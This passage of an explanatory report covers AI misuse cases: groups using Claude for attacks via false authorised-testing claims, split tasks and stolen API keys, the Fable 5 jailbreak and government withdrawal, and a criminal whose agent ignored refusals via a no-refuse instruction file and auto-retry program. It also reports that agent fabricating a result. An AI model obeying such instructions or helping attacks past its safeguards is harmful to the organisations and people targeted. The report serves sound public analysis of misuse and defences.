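All the cyberattacks in the report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only reported misuse of Fable or Mythos, the most capable Claude models, was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* adds that Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of distillation. Anthropic emphasises the stronger cyber safeguards on Fable and Mythos. Attackers also had less opportunity to use Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew for almost three weeks in June 2026. Any misuse that Anthropic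 missed would not appear in its report.

### Circumvented refusals, accepted requests and stolen keys

These groups got help from Claude in different ways.

| Group | How it got Claude's help | Harm on record |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | False claim of authorised testing | Data theft and extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations |
| GTG-5004 | No jailbreak described | Ransomware offered for sale; no identified victims |
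| GTG-1002 | False claim of authorised testing; divided tasks | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | No jailbreak described | Mail from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records |
| GTG-50014 | No jailbreak described; stolen API keys for some attacks | Millions of payment card records; data from hundreds of companies or more |
| GTG-50029 | No jailbreak described; stolen API keys throughout | Access to at least 14 organisations; a searchable site exposing people's political ties |

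Only GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 clearly used a false story to get around refusals. In the other cases, Claude may have complied with direct requests, or Anthropic may not have reported how the users got it to comply.

Some malicious users get help because their requests, like AkiraBot's, look harmless. The August 2025 report describes North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. They asked Claude to improve their CVs, explain code and write polite emails. According to the FBI, such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes. Anthropic discovered these accounts through public reporting and widened its search using information from other organisations.

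Claude's refusals blocked at least one dangerous request. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking propagandist tried to get Claude to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources.

An attacker with a stolen API key can also pass as a legitimate customer. GTG-50014 used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. If Anthropic had closed one of those accounts, the attacker could have switched to another key.

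Such keys are easy to get. Trim, who built a hacking platform on Claude, had told forum readers where to buy one for $4. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, obtained more by offering cheap access to Claude. The group sent its customers' requests to a different model, and the software it had them install stole their Anthropic credentials for resale. GTG-50020 stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the thieves in each case took the keys from customers and did not break into its own systems.

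### Can outsiders check the reports?

Security researchers criticised the November 2025 report for its lack of evidence. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that help other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report offered nothing defenders could act on, and that existing products could already detect the standard tools it described. The Stack quotes another specialist, who complained that Anthropic did not name the tools. The Stack also contrasts the report with one published a month earlier by the security company Volexity, which gave technical traces of a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

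Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable Claude's results were.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers Beaumont, though it did not help organisations without such an agreement. It doesn't answer Easterly, who had asked about Claude's part in the attacks. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not respond to the publication's requests for technical information.

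Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-weight models out of existence. Meta released such models, so LeCun also had a stake in the argument. In his opening statement to Congress a month later, Graham asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and continued American leadership in computing power, but not for restrictions on open-weight models.

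The September 2026 report is easier to use because, for several groups, Anthropic published internet addresses, web domains or the names of malicious programs, which any organisation can search for in its own records. Microsoft had also described GTG-20006's attacks through hotel wifi in July, which helps confirm that they took place. Claude's share of the work is much harder to verify because Anthropic holds the records of the conversations.

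Anthropic also chose these cases because they were new or serious, and says they are not typical. The cases therefore don't show how common such misuse is. The company's study of 832 banned accounts addresses that question more directly.

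## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing them, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers. The US Department of Commerce had barred foreign nationals from both models after researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Criminals and spies had used other Claude models to break into networks, but nobody has shown that a criminal exploited this flaw. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

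### Two versions of one model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic thought the model's hacking ability was too dangerous to offer to everyone, so it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing. In that programme, selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked requests for help with computer attacks.

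Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these classifiers to block too much. They blocked clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones such as a request to find weaknesses in a program, and a wide band of probably harmless ones, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Someone who tricked the classifiers slightly would then get only requests from this margin past them, not dangerous ones.

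According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), outside testers and its own staff attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Within days of the release, Amazon's researchers found a more limited jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

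Accounts conflict over which model the researchers jailbroke. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that they reached "portions" of Mythos, while Anthropic and the White House adviser David Sacks named Fable 5. The safeguards that failed were Fable 5's. Officials may have mentioned Mythos because the researchers had reached the underlying model, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

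### June 11 and 12

Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

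Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei argued on the calls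 that the flaw was narrow. Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it did not do so voluntarily.

The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts link the 90-minute deadline to this order, but Axios's more detailed timeline links it to the earlier phone call.

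### Why a rule about nationality affected everyone

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model in any country, including the United States. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the flaw.

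Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking would have been especially hard when businesses used the API, because Anthropic never sees their employees and clients. The order took effect immediately and threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. Its less capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

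An order limited to Fable 5's weights might have had much less effect. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the weights are the clearest example of a technology that export law can control. They never left Anthropic's servers, so such an order would have affected some of the company's employees but no ordinary customers.

### An order the government did not publish

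The government never published the order, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had often sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, this one's breadth was unprecedented.

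The text does little to explain the decision. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. He did not say which military use the models made possible, and Gizmodo notes that he did not mention cybersecurity either. Accounts of the government's reasons therefore have to rely on officials' later statements and anonymous briefings.

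Lawyers also disagree about whether using a hosted model is an export. A user abroad receives the model's answers, but not its weights or code. The Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside its export controls, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

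The department could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review article, this is unconvincing because programmers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, and the deemed-export rule exempts that version. Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument, that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone develop tools for attacks. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole and did not specify any type of answer. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the department lifted it.

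### The return of the models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, but the talks had stalled by June 16. The first concession came on June 26 and applied only to Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Those partners could use the model again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the government had allowed the riskier version back first, though only for approved organisations.

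On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in a few of the others the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

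That figure concerns one known technique, not jailbreaks in general. A small failure rate can also add up if an attacker keeps trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A real attacker would probably have less success, because repeated attempts on a hosted service leave records. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

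The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic acknowledged this and promised to reduce the errors, but it published no false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot weigh the burden on honest users against the benefit. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users soon complained of more restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. These complaints do not establish how many requests were affected.

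According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department had banned foreigners from using a model whose safeguards its own researchers rated very highly.

### Anthropic's commitments

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three promises by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded when he lifted the controls: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he did not say what would count as a breach or how Anthropic could appeal.

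Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, the company promised to:

- give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help test them;
- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the safeguards it builds in response;
- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research;
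- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have been using the same criteria when they argued about the jailbreak.

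### How dangerous was the flaw?

Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", but officials published no evidence for this claim. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. The government may have had classified evidence, but the public record supports only the much more modest finding in Amazon's report.

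Anthropic has the stronger case because it made a specific, testable claim. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the weaknesses Fable 5 found, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

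Three things weaken Anthropic's case. The company was defending its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without Amazon's report, which is not public. Its first statement described only the discovery of minor, already known weaknesses, and it did not disclose the demonstration code until June 30. Most importantly, the comparison covers only the software in the report. Weaker models may match Fable 5 on easy weaknesses but fall far behind on hard ones, so the main question is whether the same technique would also have worked on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities special to Mythos, but has not published the tests that would settle this.

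Anthropic also told officials that the technique was relatively simple, which it meant as reassurance, since other models could do the same work. But its own draft scale rates jailbreaks as more severe when they take little skill to use, so the simplicity supports Anthropic's argument only if the technique really unlocked nothing important.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the research. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) quotes her view that it demonstrated "capabilities defenders need". She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. Her opinion carries weight because few other outsiders had seen the paper, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

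Moussouris's claim that it was not a jailbreak is harder to accept. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block this behaviour, and the researchers got the model to do it anyway, which is what "jailbreak" means. A jailbreak can still unlock harmless work, particularly when a company blocks as much as Anthropic did. Sacks is right that a safeguard had failed, but that does not show that the output was dangerous, and Moussouris is probably right that it was useful for defence.

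### Was the order political?

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by ordering agencies to stop using Claude and declaring the company a "supply chain risk". After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

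Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not match Mythos's abilities, and that any future model that did would also have to go through the government before release. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials' concern extended beyond Anthropic. However, the government made that request before GPT-5.6 was released, whereas it gave Anthropic an order, backed by criminal penalties, after its model was already in use.

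Officials also had security concerns before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. These concerns make it less likely that the jailbreak was only an excuse to punish Anthropic, but they also suggest that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the order.

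Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. This view has some merit, since officials had good reason to take seriously any hole in safeguards that Anthropic itself presented as essential. Days before the June order, Amodei had also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism, neither of which the order included.

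In the Pentagon dispute, a court has since found that the government retaliated against Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a federal district court ruled for the company in August and that a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation in September. Neither ruling establishes why Lutnick issued the export order. Based on the public evidence, the most plausible explanation is that a real security report prompted the order and that distrust of Anthropic made officials more willing to choose such a severe response.

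### What the recall could and couldn't do

This case began when researchers reported a flaw, whereas AkiraBot and the Claude extortion campaign became known only after people had done harm. Anthropic could also cut off every user within hours and then give them all the repaired version, which it could not have done with a downloadable model.

The recall was poorly suited to the danger officials described. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers could get the same help from other models throughout the 18 days. Defenders lost the most capable tool for finding weaknesses. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it.

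Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also make AI companies less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. Anthropic opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### The cost of 18 days offline

Anthropic's share prospectus, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes it, warns that similar orders could damage the company's reputation, but the article gives no dollar loss for the shutdown. Published revenue figures allow only an upper limit. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) gives the company's annual revenue rate in May as $47 billion, and

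$47 billion × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $2.3 billion.

That would be all of Anthropic's revenue for 18 days. The actual loss was almost certainly far smaller, because Anthropic's other models remained on sale and customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before the shutdown. By July the annual rate had passed $65 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. At that rate the upper limit on the loss would be $3.2 billion, but the increase also shows that the shutdown did not stop the company's growth. These annual rates are unaudited and extrapolated from a short period.

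Investors also faced the risk that the government would impose controls again. After the controls ended, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures are one forecaster's opinions and don't measure actual losses.

Customers' losses are harder to estimate. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch models or wait. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check every internal tool that might still be calling Fable 5. Nobody has published a total cost for that work.

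## Language models turned to uses their makers forbid

Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 because it controlled access to the model. Meta had no such control over Llama, its open-weight language model, when researchers linked to China's army used it to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. In autumn 2026, a criminal known as BabidiGhost suppressed the refusals of an AI agent's model and got the agent to attack organisations in several countries.

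### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a version of Llama they had fine-tuned to process intelligence and answer questions relevant to military operations, in an academic paper. Some of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They also planned to explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

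The project attracted wide attention only on November 1, 2024, when Reuters reported on the paper. The Reuters article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), also describes a paper by two employees of a state-owned aircraft maker, who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics. A third paper covered the use of Llama in policing. In all three cases the evidence came from the researchers' own publications, so an army that built such a tool and published nothing would probably have escaped notice.

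Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 13B (13 billion parameters) and date its release to February 2023. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, so Pomfret and Pang's date fits the first version. Meta had offered that version only to researchers who applied for it, but someone leaked the weights within about a week of its release.

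According to the ChatBIT paper, the model did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the researchers did not explain how they measured this. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports apparently successful demonstrations in intelligence, situational analysis and mission support. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the ChatBIT paper did not say whether the army had put it into service.

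The researchers had fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of word fragments developers use to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those trillions are for pretraining, and fine-tuning needs far less. The records could easily teach a model the vocabulary and format of staff work. Pineau's doubt that the training added new capabilities is more convincing, since a small model from 2023 would still be limited in its reasoning afterward.

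### Why Meta could not enforce its licence

Llama's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's policy. Meta also said it took measures to prevent misuse, but none had stopped this project.

A licence sets conditions on a model's use but has no technical effect on the model. The maker can enforce it only after learning of a breach, and a downloaded model sends Meta no record of its use. By November 2024 Meta could learn of this breach from the paper, which named the researchers, but it still had no effective remedy. If it declared the licence void, the researchers' copy would still work. If it sued, a Chinese military institute would have little reason to obey an American court. If it refused the researchers further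 downloads, they could get the files from someone else.

The ban did influence organisations that cared about complying with it, such as American defence contractors. On November 4, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available for US national security work, including work by contractors. Fortune (2024) called it unlikely that Meta had arranged so many partnerships in a few days in response to ChatBIT, but described the announcement as partly a reply to the kind of criticism the report provoked. Meta could control only who had permission to use Llama for military purposes.

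Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said ChatBIT showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill to strengthen export controls on AI. Congress did not pass the bill before the term ended in January 2025. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced models' weights, but abandoned it in May. The rule exempted weights that a company had already published. Export controls could hardly have helped with Llama 2, because copies were already all over the world.

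### What has become of ChatBIT

There is no public evidence that the PLA put ChatBIT into service or that it harmed anyone. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, still wrote only of ChatBIT's "potential impact" in July 2025. The school noted that Meta's policy for Llama 3 also prohibited military use and was just as difficult to enforce.

The PLA's interest in such tools is much better documented than its use of this one. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to learn what it wanted from AI in areas such as command, intelligence and targeting. Llama may have helped a few researchers work faster, but the army had many other ways to pursue these goals. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie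 jar" because its best scientists worked so closely with American ones. Chinese companies have since released open-weight models far more capable than Llama 2, so a similar project today would not need an American model.

### BabidiGhost's attacks

Over nine days in November 2026, a French-speaking criminal who called himself BabidiGhost typed 1,801 orders to an agent in plain language. The agent wrote and ran the programs needed to carry them out, sending 5,779 requests to its underlying model. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* summarises the first report on him by the security company SOCRadar, published on November 20, 2026.

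The hacker's orders to the AI agent suggest that he had little technical skill. In one, quoted in Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, he asked for "13 files of 1,000 full records with IBAN, nice and tidy" (an IBAN is a bank account number). He wrote in misspelled French and sometimes could not find the files the agent had made.

The agent targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Of the 14 that SOCRadar studied closely, the agent had broken into two, partly broken into three and failed to break into four. The other five showed only signs of reconnaissance. The agent took an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of archives belonging to Belgian municipalities.

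A week later, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reported a much larger campaign against Metabase, a program companies use to view their databases. The evidence came from a second server, and ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* gives the details.

| | Report of November 20 | Report of November 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Nine days in November | October 16 to November 25 |
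| Source | A French business's server that the man had hijacked | The hijacked cloud server on which the agent ran |
| Scale | More than 50 targets | 1,093 Metabase servers taken over out of 19,979 targeted |
| Harm on record | An insurer's customer data; archives of at least 13 municipalities | Data from a Brazilian court and a Belgian software company; control of a French public body's network; at least seven payment cards captured |
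| Operator's skill | Low | Low to moderate |

The attack succeeded on about 5.5% of the targeted Metabase servers. Each takeover gave the man administrator access, which could expose every database connected to the server, but the total doesn't show how many of the 1,093 owners lost data. The campaign also sent 7,647 people in Belgium a fake demand to pay a €52 fine. The agent made up a result at least once, so SOCRadar counted only damage for which it had other evidence.

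### Which model the agent used

The company Nous Research publishes the agent software, Hermes, for anyone to use. Much like Claude Code, it lets a language model run commands and work through a task, but the user has to connect it to a model. (Nous Research also publishes language models called Hermes.) BabidiGhost had connected his agent to "deepseek-flash", a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

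It is unclear whether that model was open-weight. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, but the accounts of the case do not identify which release the label referred to. BabidiGhost did not need the weights because he used the model through a hosted service with an API key, which meant a provider could cut him off. The recorded bill was about $27.

He suppressed the refusals with a file of standing instructions that told the agent not to refuse, and a separate program that automatically retried any request the model declined. None of the accounts mentions retraining. Kathir (2026), in *Researchers Discover Cybercrime Server Containing AI Tools, Phishing Kits and Stolen Data*, describes a similar arrangement at BlackHatSect0r, a French-speaking crew whose tools BabidiGhost used. Its members had removed safety instructions from their copy of Hermes and changed a setting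 in the software.

Over the nine days, 41 refusals still remained, or 0.7% of the agent's requests. Nobody has published how many requests the model refused before the software tried again, so it is impossible to say whether the jailbreak overcame frequent refusals or the model would have helped with most of the work without it.

### An operator exposed by his own server

The case became public because BabidiGhost had left the French server's files open to the internet. The files included his orders, the agent's instructions, records of the commands he had run and much of the stolen data. SOCRadar used them to reconstruct the attacks and notified the affected organisations. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, by contrast, the investigation began with an alert from Anthropic's own monitoring.

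According to Faisal, the company supplying the model revoked the API key on November 14, six days before SOCRadar's first report. The company's reason is not public. It may have noticed the attacks, received a warning or acted over something unrelated, such as payment.

The operation continued after BabidiGhost lost the key, although the first reports had treated that loss as its end. The second server showed that he was still giving orders on November 25 and that an automatic task was running the next day. Revoking the key had interrupted part of his work for a time, but a downloaded model running on his own computers would have had no key to revoke.

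An open server also exposed BlackHatSect0r. Researchers found more than 16,000 stolen passwords, keys and other credentials on it. One of the crew's members had earlier urged followers on Telegram to protect themselves better after another gang left a server open. Cases found this way involve careless criminals, so they may be a poor guide to what more competent ones do with the same tools.

SOCRadar first described BabidiGhost as a separate and far less skilled user of the BlackHatSect0r crew's software. In its second report, a week later, it raised its estimate of his skill and wrote that he operated under the crew's name. His exact relationship with the crew remains unclear.

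### How much the agent added

BabidiGhost is one of the better-documented examples of a person with limited skill doing serious damage with an AI agent. SOCRadar had the instructions he gave the agent, so it could see what he asked for and what he left to the software. When a defence blocked the agent, it changed its tools and tactics without waiting for him to suggest how, which a ready-made attack program would not have done.

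Skilled programmers had probably built much of BabidiGhost's toolkit, however, and public code already existed for exploiting the flaw that exposed the insurer. SOCRadar found no evidence in either set of files of an attack on a previously unknown weakness. A moderately able criminal could have broken into some of the same servers with conventional software, and nobody has tested how far BabidiGhost would have got without the agent.

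Ordinary precautions often defeated the agent. All 11 programs it wrote to guess one-time login codes failed. It found 49 addresses belonging to banks but could not reach any of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved locations. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 of the agent's attack scripts. Most of the organisations that suffered had left a system unpatched, chosen a weak password or exposed something that should have been private.

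### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have repeatedly found that refusals in open-weight models are easy to remove, so they have looked for protections that still work after retraining. Such protections would have made no difference to BabidiGhost, who apparently retrained nothing, and probably little to ChatBIT, because questions about intelligence reports look much like ordinary office work. These protections are mainly meant for narrower dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

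One approach prepares the model for an attack during training. Suppose that θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. If L measures how badly a model performs at a task, the developer looks for weights that make

L_harmful(A(θ)) large and L_useful(θ) small.

The developer simulates many attacks and adjusts the model's weights until they fail. After a real attack, the model should then stay bad at the harmful task and good at everything else. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported promising results with this method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published in 2024.

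A real attacker may not use any of the attacks that the developer simulated. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this defence and another, and found that small changes to the attack sometimes defeated the defences. The researchers warned that testing a safeguard against only a few attacks can easily make it look more durable than it is.

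Filtering the training data has given better results. For *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text that could help someone make biological weapons. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million word fragments of such text, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. This work is the source of the tenfold advantage over later defences cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

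The protection has limits even in biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Agents routinely search for information, so filtering protects less in agents. Someone with enough data and computing power can also train the missing knowledge back in. The experiment used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of what its developers had removed.

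Other defences work only if the person doing the fine-tuning cooperates. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with safety examples. These can help a business that has weakened its model by accident, but someone who wants a model without refusals will leave them out.

No method reliably prevents harmful fine-tuning, but a developer can measure what it would achieve, as OpenAI did before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks. The fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, in both fields, and added only slightly to what existing open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the weights. The test covered the training methods and tools that OpenAI's staff had in 2025, but anyone who downloaded gpt-oss can keep trying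 better ones.

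## How common misuse is and how much the models add

Companies and journalists mostly publish cases that are new or serious, so the famous ones are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. A few harms have usable figures on how much of the material comes from AI. Language models wrote at least half of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025, and AI images made up 1% of the abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation acted on that year. There is no such figure for hacking, and the closest substitute is a study of accounts that Anthropic banned.

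### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show what the person had been doing. They summarised each account's activity, then matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different methods.

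| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

The malware figure represents 560 accounts. A slightly wider category, building any kind of attack capability, includes 574 (69%). Most of these users therefore used Claude to prepare for attacks, and few used it to find their way around a network they had already entered. An account counts towards these figures even if its malware never reached a victim.

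The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers who use AI are becoming more numerous and more dangerous, but a rising share doesn't show that the number of attackers grew. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

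People's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people attempt serious attacks. But the score measures how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded, and Anthropic's staff had to judge people's skill from that same activity.

### Why bans can't give a rate of misuse

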